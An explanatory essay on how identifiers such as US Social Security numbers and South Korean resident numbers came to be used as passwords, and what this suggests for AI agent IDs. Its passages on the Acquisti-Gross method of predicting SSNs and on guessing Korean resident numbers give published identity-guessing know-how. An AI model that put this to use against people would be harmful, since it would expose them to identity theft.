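# How identifiers get repurposed for accountability, and what that predicts for AI agent IDs

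## What an identifier can and cannot prove

An identifier is a name, number or mark that picks out one person, thing or program. Bank account numbers, aircraft tail numbers and washing machine serial numbers mostly do this well. Problems tend to start when people use an identifier for a second purpose. The US government began issuing Social Security numbers in 1936 to track workers in a pension scheme, and decades later businesses were treating knowledge of the number as proof of a caller's identity. Researchers now propose identifiers for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision. One aim is to let people find out who is responsible for what an agent does. Whether these identifiers will also pick up further uses depends partly on what an identifier can prove, which is very little on its own.

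### The basic terms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the rules that federal agencies follow when they check who is using their online services. NIST's *Glossary* for the current edition, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025), defines an identifier as a data object that belongs to one entity within a given context and to no other entity in that context. The context matters because account 4471 at one bank has no connection with account 4471 at another. The definition doesn't limit who may know or recite the identifier. If only its owner knew it, nobody else could use it to look up the owner's file.

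An attribute is a characteristic of someone or something, such as a name, a date of birth or an address. An authenticator is something that the right person possesses and controls and can use to support a claim of identity, such as a password or a device that holds a cryptographic key. NIST's guidelines require every authenticator to contain a secret. This excludes questions about a first pet or a mother's maiden name, which an earlier edition had already dropped because the answers are often "private but not secret", as NIST's *Authenticators and Verifiers* puts it. A fingerprint isn't secret either, so the guidelines accept it only in combination with a physical authenticator.

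Binding is the link between an identifier and the party or program it is supposed to belong to, together with the evidence for that link. A credential ties an identifier, and sometimes other attributes, to at least one authenticator the holder controls, on the issuer's authority. Authorisation is the decision to grant access. The relying party is whoever accepts an identifier or credential and acts on it, such as a bank, a website or a court.

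The NIST glossary has no entry for attribution, the tracing of an act to the party responsible for it. The nearest entry is non-repudiation, the capability to protect against someone falsely denying a transaction. The omission is understandable because the document is about letting the right people into online services, but most questions of accountability come up after login.

### A caller recites an account number

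Suppose someone rings a phone company, reads out an account number and asks for a list of last month's calls. When the clerk looks up the number, they learn which account the caller wants to discuss and that the caller has its number. The customer has that number, but so does anyone who has opened the customer's post, shared a flat with them, worked for the billing contractor or bought a stolen customer file. The number identifies one account among millions but hardly narrows down who might be calling. The clerk could ask for a further attribute, such as a date of birth, but plenty of people may know that too.

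The clerk needs an authenticator to find out whether the caller is the customer. Whether the customer may have the list is a question of authorisation, which is easy to answer here because the records are the customer's own. If the customer says a month later that they never rang, the company has an attribution problem. It must establish who made the call, and a note in the log that the caller "gave the account number" does not establish that.

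American phone companies checked callers' identities by asking for Social Security numbers and maiden names, and this failed on a large scale. *Implementation of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (2007), an order from their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), describes the results. Websites openly sold people's call records, often promising delivery within hours or days. The sellers got the records by "pretexting", which meant phoning the company and pretending to be the customer. A Chicago police official requested the records of an undercover narcotics officer's phone and received accurate ones within four hours. State attorneys general told the FCC that data brokers could get almost any personal detail, including the ones phone companies asked for.

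The FCC's remedy closely follows the distinction between identifier and authenticator. As of June 2026, the rule (eCFR, *Privacy of Customer Information*) bars a company from reading out call details to a caller who offers only account information or "readily available biographical information", which includes the Social Security number. The caller must give a password, or else the company can send the list to the address on file or call the customer back on the number of record. There is a small exception for callers who can describe the calls without help. Calling back tests whether the person controls the phone line, which the clerk's caller-ID display can't do because, as the FCC observed, pretexters can easily fake the number it shows.

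Two details of the rule concern binding. An address counts only after 30 days on file, because an impostor could otherwise change the address and then ask for the records. The company also may not rely on biographical or account details when it sets up a password for an existing customer or replaces a forgotten one. If it could, an impostor who knew a customer's maiden name could use it to get a password, so the password would be no better evidence of identity than the maiden name.

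An identifier becomes more useful as more people know it, but this also makes it less useful as an authenticator, so one number can do both jobs only for a while. In *The Future of the Social Security Number*, the lawyer Paul Rosenzweig (2018) told a committee of the US Congress that, as an identifier, the Social Security number was no different from his bank account number. He testified that its growing use to authenticate people had made it widely known, and therefore useless for that purpose.

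### Digital signatures

A digital signature avoids this difficulty because the signer proves possession of a secret without handing it over. The signer's software generates a private key, which stays with the signer, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. The software computes the signature from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then run a check that succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature and nobody has changed the message since. The checker can't use the public key to make signatures, whereas with a password or any other shared secret, either side could have produced the message. A copied signature remains valid, so a website that uses signatures for login asks for a signature on a new random value each time. A valid signature tells the relying party that someone used a particular private key, but not who used it. Linking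 the key to a person requires a separate step called binding, often done with a certificate in which a third party vouches for the link. Even then, if a thief takes the key, the thief's signatures will pass the check.

### ORCID, DOI and marks for AI

In academic publishing, an ORCID iD identifies a researcher and a DOI identifies a digital object such as a paper or dataset. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares both with its proposed identifiers for AI and notes that there is no reliable way to verify a claim that a particular ORCID iD or DOI belongs to the person or object carrying it. Anyone can type another scholar's iD under a manuscript or print the DOI of a respectable paper on a doctored copy. A careful reader could look up the DOI and compare the two files, but the evidence would come from the comparison, and the DOI would only help the reader find the original.

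ORCID would dispute half of this. It forbids systems to collect iDs by hand when they can collect them directly from the holder, and according to its *What's so special about signing in*, only a researcher with the right username and password can authenticate an iD. Both accounts are right, because Chan and colleagues describe the number alone and ORCID describes the number plus a login. But even a login shows a journal only that the person submitting a paper controls a certain ORCID account, not that they wrote the paper.

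Developers and researchers have devised ways to identify AI models, outputs and agents, and these invite the same scrutiny. A model fingerprint is a natural or planted feature of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or behaviour that lets someone recognise the model or others derived from it. A watermark is a hidden signal in AI output that lets a detector recognise the output's origin. An agent ID identifies an AI agent and carries or links to information such as the agent's provider, permissions or principal (the person or organisation it acts for).

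### Four new uses

Makers of identifiers usually want to tell things apart. Other people then find further uses for them, and four come up again and again.

The phone clerk's mistake illustrates the first, proof of identity. When someone knows or displays the identifier, a relying party takes that as a sign that the holder is present. This works only while other people don't know the identifier.

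Identifiers also serve as evidence of who did something. An investigator finds an identifier in a log, on a file or in a message, and infers that its holder was responsible. This inference requires that nobody else could have put the identifier there, and that the record has remained unaltered until someone examines it, possibly years later. Keeping the identifier secret at the moment of use is therefore not enough.

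An identifier doesn't have to be secret to be used for joining records. Two organisations that hold the same number for a person can match their files even if that person never presents the number to anyone. Unlike a false proof of identity, which harms people because the conclusion is wrong, joined records can harm people even when every match is correct. NIST recommends pseudonymous identifiers partly for these reasons. They let a website recognise a returning user by a meaningless string without learning anything else about that user.

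The last use is as a condition of access, where a service turns away anyone without the identifier. The holder may not have to prove anything beyond having one, and the requirement disadvantages people who have none. Chan and colleagues expect this to happen with AI agents. If services begin to require IDs, people who run their own agents could be locked out unless IDs are easy to get, and people who have IDs could lend them.

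Each organisation that requires a number for access also stores it, which makes records easier to link but makes the number less reliable as proof of identity. Scholars call this kind of gradual, contestable widening of a number's use "function creep".

### The chain from act to remedy

Holding someone to account takes several steps, and an identifier helps with only some of them. An act has to leave a trace. The trace has to lead to a program or an account, and from there to a responsible person or organisation. Then a remedy has to reach them, such as a refund, a ban, damages or a prosecution.

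act → mark → program or account → responsible person → remedy

More evidence that an identity document is valid cannot substitute for evidence that the person presenting it is its owner. NIST (2022) warned agencies against this substitution when it answered their questions about the previous edition of its guidelines. An agency that finds it awkward to compare an applicant's face with the photograph on the document might instead check more of the applicant's data against official records. The extra data helps show that the document is valid, but a thief could still be holding it.

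The first link fails when there is no mark, because nobody kept a log or the user removed the watermark. It also fails when the mark is misleading. Chan and colleagues distinguish three such attacks on agent IDs. An attacker can alter an ID on its way to the relying party, forge one from a trusted issuer, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to the attacker's own agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures deal with the first two. The third is harder to prevent because the ID is authentic, and it requires binding the ID to the particular output or request.

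A genuine identifier may still not identify what an investigator is looking for. Chan and colleagues point out that a watermark typically shows that AI produced a piece of content, but not which system did. An API token, the string that a program presents to an online service, usually identifies a user or device to that service but not to others. An investigator looking for one instance, meaning one running copy of an AI system with its own history of interaction, might identify only a product that millions of people use.

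The step from account to person can probably fail in the most ways. Thieves steal passwords, and families share phones. In a session hijack, the attacker takes over after the real customer has logged in, so every check on the login passes. NIST also describes cross-site request forgery, in which a customer with a bank website open in one window clicks a malicious link in an email and unknowingly authorises a large transfer. The bank's records would show a valid login by the right person to the right account, even though the customer never meant to make the payment.

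The step that binds an authenticator to an account can be the weak point. The digital identity specialist Nat Sakimura argues in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance* (2025) that the current guidelines let a user add a strong authenticator during a session that began with a weak one. An attacker who has stolen only a password could then add their own security key, and the account would look better protected than before. The same worry applies to phone numbers, and NIST's rules treat changing the registered number as binding a new authenticator, which requires the same checks.

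Programs make this link even harder to establish. An AI agent may be following its principal's instructions, malfunctioning, or following instructions that an attacker put in a web page it read, and its ID would be the same in each case. *Mapping of SP800-53 IA to SP 800-63* reproduces a US federal security control, IA-2, that requires agencies to associate each user's identity with the processes acting for that user. This association establishes whose process it was, but not whether the user wanted what it did. NIST's guidelines add little, since they cover natural persons and do not explicitly address authentication between machines or programs' access to services on a person's behalf.

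Finally, a known culprit may be bankrupt, abroad or beyond the reach of any applicable law. The company running a harmful agent may also ignore reports about it, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge in one of their scenarios. Worse, the wrong person may be held responsible. The phone company's log records the pretexter's call under the victim's account, so anyone relying on the log would identify the victim as the caller. Chan and colleagues expect similar false accusations if people depend too heavily on agent IDs that others can fake, and note that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as the sole or conclusive evidence.

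## How the Social Security number came to be used as a password

The Social Security Act of 1935 promised American workers pensions based on their career earnings. The Social Security Board therefore had to open accounts for about 26 million workers and record the wages that every employer reported for each of them. Names could not reliably distinguish these workers. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), an article in the agency's own journal, repeats a news item about the Fred Smiths of New York City, whom creditors and courts confused so often that they formed a company, Fred Smiths, Incorporated, to sort out who was who. Fingerprints would have tied each account to a particular person, and several government departments already used them, but the public associated them with crime. The Board chose a nine-digit number and began issuing it in November 1936.

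Post office staff typed the first Social Security cards from what applicants wrote on a form. The agency did not ask every applicant for evidence of identity until 1978. This was probably tolerable for a pension scheme, since a worker who gave a false name would mostly cause errors in their own account. But it meant that the number was only weakly linked to any particular person.

For many years, Social Security cards carried the words "NOT FOR IDENTIFICATION". A federal advisory committee explained in *The Social Security Number as a Standard Universal Identifier* (1973) that the words meant people should not accept a card, by itself, as evidence that the person presenting it was its owner. The law never forbade uses of the number outside Social Security, though many Americans thought the words meant that it did.

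An early accident showed that a Social Security number was weak evidence of who was using it. In 1938 the E.H. Ferree Company of Lockport, New York, put a sample Social Security card in its wallets to show that a card would fit. A vice president decided to print the real number of his secretary, Hilda Schrader Whitcher, on the sample. Woolworth's and other department stores sold the wallets, and many buyers assumed that the number inside was now theirs. According to the Social Security Administration, 5,755 people were using it in 1943, the peak year, and 12 were still using it in 1977. The agency received 40,000 incorrect earnings reports under the number and had to move them one by one to the right accounts. Some retellings, such as Financial Advisor's *Why the U.S. Can't Kick Its Addiction to Social Security Numbers*, misreport this figure as 40,000 people. The agency cancelled the number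 and gave Whitcher a new one.

Thousands of the buyers gave Whitcher's number to their employers, though they weren't pretending to be her, and the employers passed it on. An employer couldn't tell whose number it was from the nine digits on a form, but the agency could, because it had the name that went with the number. The damage was mostly clerical, since in 1943 knowing someone's number got you almost nothing.

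### The spread through government and business

The Board itself first extended the number's use in January 1937, when it decided that state unemployment insurance agencies should use the number rather than invent their own. Some employers began to prefer job applicants who already had one, and within months the Board was issuing numbers to anyone who applied. Less than a year after the first cards went out, the number was already an informal condition of access to some jobs.

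Histories of the number usually emphasize Executive Order 9397, which President Roosevelt issued in 1943. It directed federal agencies to use the Social Security number whenever they created a new system of permanent account numbers for individuals. The stated reason was economy. The 1973 committee found no evidence that the order had any practical effect for almost two decades. The Civil Service Commission, whose proposal had led to the order, couldn't get the money to number federal employees until 1961.

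The bigger change came from taxation. In 1961 the Internal Revenue Service decided to identify taxpayers by their Social Security numbers, and it began doing so in 1962. Large offices were getting computers at about the same time, which made a unique number far more useful for sorting files. Medicare enrolment extended the number to older people from 1965. The Veterans Administration put the number on hospital records in 1966, and the Department of Defense made it the military identification number in 1969. In 1970 Congress required banks, credit unions and securities dealers to obtain every customer's number.

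That law put the number in the files of private firms across the country, and little prevented them from using it for other purposes. The Social Security Administration's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968* records that the number was already being considered as an American standard for personal identification, and that the agency had no power to forbid outside uses. A private business may still generally refuse service or credit to someone who won't give their number, according to the agency's policy manual (Social Security Administration, 2024).

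Credit bureaus, the private firms that track how people repay their debts, adopted the number more gradually. They began computerising in the mid-1960s, according to the historian Josh Lauer's *Database Panic*. The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *The Social Security Number* (1977) reports that a decade later TRW Credit Data, one of the largest bureaus, still matched its roughly 50 million records mainly by name, address, zip code and age. By 1989 TRW had submitted tapes with 140 million names and numbers to the Social Security Administration to find out which numbers were wrong. The commissioner stopped the checks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social Security Files Barred in Credit Checks*.

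In all of these cases, an organisation used the number as an identifier, to keep each person's records together and separate from everyone else's. None of these uses required the number to be secret.

### The 1973 committee's objections

By the early 1970s many people feared that the Social Security number would become a universal label for tracking Americans from birth to death. The Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare asked an advisory committee on personal data systems to look into it. The committee listed eight criteria for a "standard universal identifier" and measured the number against them.

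| Criterion | Requirement | The number in 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | One label per person, one person per label | Over 4.2 million people had two or more |
| Permanence | No change during life, and no reuse while records remain active | Met in almost all cases |
| Ubiquity | Everyone who needs identifying has one | Nearly all adults, far fewer children |
| Availability | Anyone who needs it can easily obtain or verify it | Mixed, but more and more sources could supply it |
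| Indispensability | Rewards or penalties make people remember and report it correctly | Growing, though some people had reasons to falsify it |
| Arbitrariness | It contains no information | The opening digits gave the state of issue |
| Brevity | It is as short as possible | Letters and digits together would have been shorter |
| Reliability | It has a built-in check for copying errors | No check, so most random nine-digit numbers looked valid |

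The committee concluded that the number only approximated a universal identifier. Its criteria for such an identifier also show why one would make a bad password. Availability means that anyone who needs the identifier can get it, and indispensability means that people keep reporting it, so an identifier that fully met both criteria would be public knowledge.

The committee opposed a universal identifier in the United States "now or in the foreseeable future" because the country had no adequate legal safeguards for computerised records. A shared number would encourage organisations to link their files, and people could then lose benefits or status because of records they had never seen. They would usually have no chance to object or to find out which files had been linked. The committee wanted to halt the drift towards a universal identifier until safeguards existed and had proved effective.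 Congress adopted part of its advice in the Privacy Act of 1974.

Four years later the Privacy Protection Study Commission also recommended against a universal label for the time being, but it thought people arguing about the number had missed the real problem, because organisations could join records without it. The National Driver Register, a federal index of suspended licences, handled 94,000 inquiries a day using names and birth dates, plus details such as height and eye colour to separate people who shared both. The commission argued that if Congress restricted the number, organisations would bear a large cost and then find another way to match their files. It preferred rules on which exchanges of records were acceptable.

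This is a good answer to people who blame the number for record linkage, but it is less helpful to someone whose bank treats the number as proof of identity.

### From finding the file to checking the person

The 1973 committee also observed, in another chapter of its report, *Recommendations Regarding Use of the Social Security Number*, that use of the number "as a password, or authenticator of identity" seemed to be proliferating. For example, shops and banks wanted more than a name when customers bought things by credit card or cashed cheques. The committee called the practice convenient but unnecessary. It was also risky, because the numbers circulated so widely that an impostor could find out someone else's.

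The members had experienced this themselves. When they met one Saturday in a locked government building, each had to phone a guard, who was out of sight, from outside the entrance and give a name and Social Security number for the guard to check against a list. The members were struck by how easily someone could have impersonated any of them, because some organisations published their employees' or members' numbers in rosters.

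By 1977 the practice was ordinary. The Privacy Protection Study Commission wrote that people rarely used the number to say who they were, but more often to confirm it, "as when an individual wants to cash a check." The commission's definition of authentication, which was typically a matter of giving a fact known to both the individual and the organisation, helps explain why this seemed reasonable. In its example, a bank customer gives his name and then his account number, and the clerk accepts his identity after finding the number on a list. Unlike NIST's present rules, the definition doesn't require the fact to be secret.

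*Social Security Number Isn't a Private Affair*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times report, is limited evidence for when the number came to be used as a password. It says credit bureaus asked for the number as a unique "authenticator" of identity, but it also quotes a TRW spokesman as saying that the company could find a report without it, provided that no two people shared the same name, address and birth date. This suggests that the bureaus wanted the number mainly to pick the right file. The 1977 commission had called that "record authentication", as distinct from "personal authentication", and it is closer to identification than to the use of a password.

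So the change of use had happened by 1973. It probably didn't start much before the 1960s, because until then few shops and banks would have had customers' numbers on file to check against. Clerks and managers needed a quick way to check who a customer was and already had the number, so the change happened without any decision comparable to the executive order or the tax rule.

The agencies most familiar with the number were more careful. In 1988, people requesting their records from the Social Security Administration had to give their number, name, date and place of birth, and parents' names. The Internal Revenue Service asked callers for details of a particular return. These facts were not very secret either, but neither agency accepted the number alone as proof of identity.

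Outside government, organizations used the number as both an identifier and a password. In *Risks of Social Security Numbers* (1995), the computer security writer Simson Garfinkel wrote that his bank asked for his number before giving him a balance, as though it were a secret they shared. His health insurer used the same number as his account number, and his graduate school had used it as his student number. Some other universities accepted it as the password for registering by telephone, so anyone who knew a student's number could drop that student's courses. Garfinkel also described a new telephone line at the credit bureau Equifax, which would send a credit report to anyone who could supply an address, a birth date and a Social Security number. The courier left the report on the doorstep without asking for a signature.

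### Why each new holder weakens the secret

An organisation that uses the Social Security number to check callers has to keep a copy for comparison. Each copy can leak, and a leak from one organisation lets a thief pass the checks at all the others. Even a careful bank therefore depends on how well the customer's dentist, landlord and old university protect the number.

A simple calculation shows how fast this adds up. Suppose that each organisation holding a number has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, that *n* organisations hold it, and that leaks are independent of one another. The chance that the number is still secret after *t* years is

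(1 − p)^(n × t)

If each holder of a Social Security number has a 0.5% chance of leaking it each year, a number with one holder has about a 95% chance of staying secret for ten years. With 50 holders, the chance is 0.995 to the power of 500, or about 8%.

These inputs are invented, and real leaks aren't independent. If many of the 50 organisations used the same contractor, their leaks would tend to happen together, and the number would be more likely to stay secret. The calculation also leaves out relatives, stolen wallets and dishonest employees, all of which make exposure more likely. If every organisation cut its risk tenfold, the chance of the number staying secret would rise to about 78%. But no organisation can do this alone, and the other 49 may have little reason to try.

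The risk of exposure grows over time because people keep the number for life. The Social Security Administration will issue a new number to a victim of misuse who has third-party evidence, but calls this a last resort because the person's records remain under the old one. With 50 holders at the original risk, the chance that a number stays secret for 50 years is less than one in 100,000.

Many Social Security numbers were visible without any leak. *The Story of the Social Security Number* quotes a presidential task force which found that about 42 million Medicare cards displayed the holder's full number in 2004. That year, 41 states and three quarters of US counties also showed numbers in public records, mostly court and property files.

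*Security in Numbers* (2008), a report by the US Federal Trade Commission, traced the trouble to this dual use. Thieves valued the number because businesses accepted it as proof of identity, and they could get it partly because businesses used it everywhere as an identifier. Companies told the commission that they kept using it as an identifier because no other label was permanent, unique and common to so many organisations. Removing it from files could also be slow, and the hardware chain Home Depot took about two years to remove the numbers it didn't need.

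The commission mainly advised making the number less useful to thieves by having businesses check identity in better ways. It thought trying to make the number secret again was a weaker remedy, since too many copies were already in circulation. A business could still ask for the number to find a customer's records, then use something else to check identity. Some firms did this by using the number to look up a credit file and asking about its contents, such as the size of a mortgage payment. This was better than relying on the number alone, but it only worked if the thief hadn't seen the credit file too.

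### Guessing numbers from birthdays

An impostor might not need a leak to get someone's number. Until 2011 the agency assigned numbers in a pattern, and *Predicting Social Security numbers from public data* (2009), by Alessandro Acquisti and Ralph Gross of Carnegie Mellon University, showed that the pattern revealed much more than people had thought.

The first three digits of a Social Security number indicated the state of application, the next two were a group number, and the last four ran in order from 0001 to 9999. After 9999, the agency moved to the state's next three-digit code, and after using all of the state's codes it moved to the next group number. Two people who applied in the same state at about the same time therefore had similar numbers. This mattered little while people applied at many different ages. But in 1989 the agency began extending nationwide a scheme that let parents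 request a number when they registered a birth. The scheme was meant to reduce fraud, but it also made a person's date and state of birth a good guide to when and where they had received their number.

Acquisti and Gross learned the pattern from the Death Master File, which the Social Security Administration publishes so that businesses can catch anyone using a dead person's number. It lists the names, numbers and birth dates of people whose deaths the agency knows about. The researchers took the entries for people born between 1973 and 2003 and sorted them by state and birthday. To predict someone's number, they looked at people in the file born in the same state around the same date, and used the most common first five digits in that group as their guess. They then fitted a line relating birth dates to the last four digits and used it to guess the rest. If the whole number was wrong, they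 tried the numbers just above and below it.

They tested the method on more than half a million records from the file, predicting each person's number without using that person's own record.

| Success rate | Born 1973–1988 | Born 1989–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| First five digits, one guess | 7% | 44% |
| Whole number, up to 100 guesses | 0.08% | 0.9% |
| Whole number, up to 1,000 guesses | 0.8% | 8.5% |

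For comparison, 1,000 random guesses at a nine-digit number would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including the right one. The method worked best in small states, where the assigned numbers advanced slowly. It got the first five digits right in one guess for 90% of the people born in Vermont in 1995, but for only 2% of those born in California in 1980.

The researchers also tested their predictions on 621 living students at one university, using birth dates and home towns from the students' social network profiles. Most of the students were born in large states before the birth registration scheme. The researchers compared their predictions with the true numbers from the university's enrolment office, through a procedure that let them see only the overall results. They got the first five digits right for 6.3% of the students, close to the 7% for the same cohort in the death file.

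A thief who had a narrow range of possible Social Security numbers for someone would still need a way to test them. Acquisti and Gross suggested that a thief could use online credit card applications, partly because credit bureaus sometimes accepted a number with only seven of its nine digits correct. They estimated that someone with 10,000 hijacked computers, applying in the names of 18-year-olds born in West Virginia, could confirm up to 47 identities a minute. Nobody ran this attack, and the figure depends on guesses about how quickly card issuers would block repeated failures.

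A spokesman for the Social Security Administration called the suggestion that Acquisti had cracked a code "a dramatic exaggeration", as reported in Discover's *Researchers Guess Social Security Numbers From Public Data*. He said the agency was already planning random assignment for unrelated reasons. That is believable, because it had proposed the change in 2007, when several states were running short of numbers. The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected instead, in *Social Security Numbers are Not Random* (2009), that the numbers were not secret anyway, and that a thief who wanted a million of them would sooner break into one of the many databases that held them.

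Schneier was probably right about what thieves would do. But the study also undermined a remedy popular among legislators and companies, who had been hiding the first five digits on documents and leaving the last four visible. The first five were the easy ones to predict, so these documents displayed the part that a thief couldn't work out from a birthday.

Random assignment began in 2011. It removed the pattern from new numbers but didn't change the hundreds of millions already issued, including those of the children born after 1989 whose numbers were the easiest to guess. Time's *How Banks Are Aiding and Abetting Identity Theft* pointed out when the change took effect that thieves still wanted the last four digits most.

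They were also the ones that businesses asked for. In 2018 Associated Bank emailed customers a temporary password for its new website, made up of the first four letters of their surname and the last four digits of their Social Security number (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018). In the same year Rosenzweig told Congress that incidents such as the Equifax breach had effectively disclosed the vast majority of numbers. He called relying on the number as proof of identity "borderline cybersecurity malpractice", and said he had just used its last four digits to verify his own identity when renewing his bar membership. The practice has persisted on customer service calls, according to AARP's *The 9-Digit Number That Changed America's Identity*.

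### What the fraud figures can measure

Official figures don't show how much harm this habit has caused. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2008 that criminals had opened new accounts in the names of 1.8 million Americans in 2005. Another 6.5 million people had suffered only misuse of their existing bank or credit accounts. The commission presumed that most of the new-account cases involved the victim's Social Security number, since lenders usually ask for one, but it didn't know what else the thieves had presented. People who gave evidence to the commission disagreed about whether a name and number were enough to open an account.

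More recent totals are larger but no more specific. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023), a US Justice Department survey report, estimated that 23.9 million people, or about 9% of residents aged 16 and over, had been victims in the previous year. Their losses came to $16.4 billion, according to a summary by the department's Office for Victims of Crime. For 76% of them, the latest incident involved only one kind of existing account, such as a credit card. A thief can use a copied card number without knowing the owner's Social Security number, so a large part of the total may not involve Social Security numbers.

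The count from complaints is much smaller. The Federal Trade Commission received more than 1.3 million reports of identity theft in 2025, with credit card abuse the largest category, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*. Somebody has to notice a theft and report it, and both are unlikely in synthetic identity theft, where a thief combines a real or invented Social Security number with a made-up name. The number may belong to a small child or to nobody.

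Data on breaches don't settle the matter either. In the 2021 survey, 24% of identity theft victims had been notified of a breach at an organisation that held their information, compared with 11% of other people, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *Bureau of Justice Statistics Releases Identity Theft Data*. Leaked data may well have led to some of the thefts. But people with many accounts have more chances both to receive a notice and to suffer a theft, so there would be some gap even without that. In the commission's own earlier survey, 56% of victims did not know how the thief had obtained their information.

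Even when a thief used the number, it may not have been what the business accepted as proof of identity. The thief might have given it to bring up the victim's file and then shown a forged driving licence. A stricter business would have stopped some impostors, but others would have come back with better documents. To estimate the harm from accepting the number as proof, researchers would need to know what each impostor presented and which checks they passed. The commission said in 2008 that it knew of no reliable data on how thieves were passing the checks, and totals that sort victims by the type of account misused don't show this.

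## South Korea's use of resident numbers to trace online speakers

American businesses began using the Social Security number as a password without anyone deciding that they should. In South Korea, a law pushed websites towards a similar use of the national resident number. Legislators wanted to make posts traceable, so that people who posted abuse online would know they could be identified.

### A number for keeping track of residents

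Park Chung-hee's military government introduced the Resident Registration Act in 1962. Everyone had to register their name, sex, date of birth and address with the local authorities, and households had to report when they moved. *The Evolution of the Resident Registration System in Korea* (Yoon, Lee and Chu, 2015) argues that the government wanted the register for control and surveillance, and hardly at all for welfare. In 1968, after North Korean commandos tried to kill Park, the government added a 12-digit personal number. The Korea Herald's *Court allows changes to national IDs* describes the number as part of an effort to track down spies.

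The number grew to 13 digits in 1975. The first six gave the holder's date of birth, the seventh their sex and the next four their place of birth. The twelfth gave the order of registration among people who shared all of these. The last was a check digit, calculated by multiplying the first 12 digits in turn by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 2, 3, 4 and 5, adding up the results and dividing the sum by 11. Subtracting the remainder from 11 gave a number whose last digit was the check digit.

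The Social Security number had no such check, so the Korean number was better in this respect. But the Korean number revealed its holder's age and sex to anyone who saw it, and anyone who knew the formula could make up a number that passed. To catch invented numbers, a website had to check each one against records that paired numbers with names.

### How a rule about comments led to stores of numbers

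The first real-name rule, from 2004, dealt with elections. Cho and Kim write in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* that online campaigning was very important in the 2002 presidential race, which also brought many rumours about the candidates. They date the rule's first use to 2005. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021) describes a later version. During a campaign, a news site had to check the real name of anyone who posted support for or opposition to a party or candidate, and delete posts that lacked a mark of verification. The interior minister or a credit information company kept the results and gave them to the National Election Commission on request.

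Pressure for a broader law grew after several episodes of online harassment. In 2005 a woman refused to clean up after her dog on the Seoul subway, and a witness posted photographs of her. Within days strangers had identified her and were asking for information about her relatives. Many people also blamed malicious comments for a series of celebrity suicides (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). The National Assembly passed the broader law with support from both main parties, and it took effect in July 2007.

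The verification requirement initially covered portals and video-sharing sites with at least 300,000 users a day, and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. Commenters could still use nicknames in public if the site had verified who they were.

Websites collected resident numbers even though the law didn't require them to. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*, the 2012 ruling that struck down the law, explains why. A decree let sites choose among several verification methods, including government-approved digital certificates, outside verification companies, faxed documents and meetings in person. Faxes and meetings were impractical for a site with hundreds of thousands of visitors,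 and few sites used certificates. Credit rating agencies, however, offered a quick service that checked a user's name against their resident number. The site then had to keep its verification records until six months after the user's post came down, or indefinitely if the post was never removed.

A match showed that the name and resident number belonged together, but not that the person typing them was their owner. This repeated the phone clerk's mistake, and people exploited it at once. In August 2007 the information ministry said that some users had signed up to portals with stolen identities. More than nine million members of Naver, the largest portal, had checked which usernames were registered under their details and erased 104,000 of them, "possibly due to identity theft or other reasons", an official said in The Korea Times' *Identity Theft Hits Portal Sites* (2007).

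Many websites were asking for resident numbers before the 2007 rules, although Korea Information Society's *Korea dropping real name internet id* (2011) traces the demands to those rules. In a 2006 survey that Yoon and colleagues cite, 65.6% of businesses that requested the number on their websites said they mainly wanted it to verify users. Cho and Kim note that most large sites already checked identity at sign-up, so existing members had nothing further to do when the law took effect. The law made this common practice mandatory for the biggest sites and required them to keep the evidence.

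### The Nate and Cyworld breach

In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The two sites had 35 million users in a country of about 50 million people, and the regulator thought the hackers had taken data on almost all of these users. *Personal info of 35 mil. Nate, Cyworld users feared leaked* (Yoon, 2011) lists names, usernames, email addresses and phone numbers, along with resident numbers and passwords in encrypted form. The breach was the country's largest, but the shopping site Auction had already lost the details of more than 10 million users in 2008.

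SK Communications said that the resident numbers were safe because it had encoded them with "the highest level of technology", but their safety depended on the method. A person's birth date and sex determined the first seven digits of their number, and the check digit could be calculated from the others. That left five unknown digits, or 100,000 possibilities, so a thief who could test guesses against the encoded copies would soon find the right number. The regulator was more worried about the phone numbers, because fraudsters who know a lot about someone can pose convincingly as the police or a bank.

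The lawyer Dan Cooper wrote the following month that the real-name law had made the breach worse. This is plausible, but the law's effect is hard to measure because Nate might have kept the numbers without it. The interior ministry was already planning to abolish the law, and by the end of the year Nate, Naver and several other large companies had said they would stop storing the numbers.

### Guessing the rest of the number

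In *On the Guessability of Resident Registration Numbers in South Korea*, Song, Kim and Huh tested how well a stranger could guess the last five digits of a resident number. They searched Chinese websites for two days and found 3,007 Korean names with resident numbers, probably from earlier leaks. They entered the pairs into a Korean website that checked names against numbers, and 2,326 were valid.

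The five digits were far from random. Many people in the sample came from a few large cities, and 76.3% had 1 as their twelfth digit because nobody of the same sex and birthday had registered before them in the same place. The researchers learned these patterns from nine tenths of the sample and used them to guess the numbers in the remaining tenth, starting with the most common combinations. They repeated this for each tenth and ran the whole process ten times.

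The method needed an average of 4,892.5 guesses to find a number, compared with 32,974.9 for counting through the possibilities. Every attempt succeeded within about 10,000 guesses. These figures apply to an attacker who knows the victim's name, sex and birth date. They also come from people whose data had already leaked, who may not have been typical.

Someone guessing a resident number also needs a way to test the guesses, and websites that checked names against numbers provided one. Song and colleagues found that most of the verification systems they examined set no limit on failed attempts. They calculated that a limit of seven would stop 99.94% of attacks. Attacks would still succeed against about one victim in 1,700, so a thief with a long list of names would still find some numbers.

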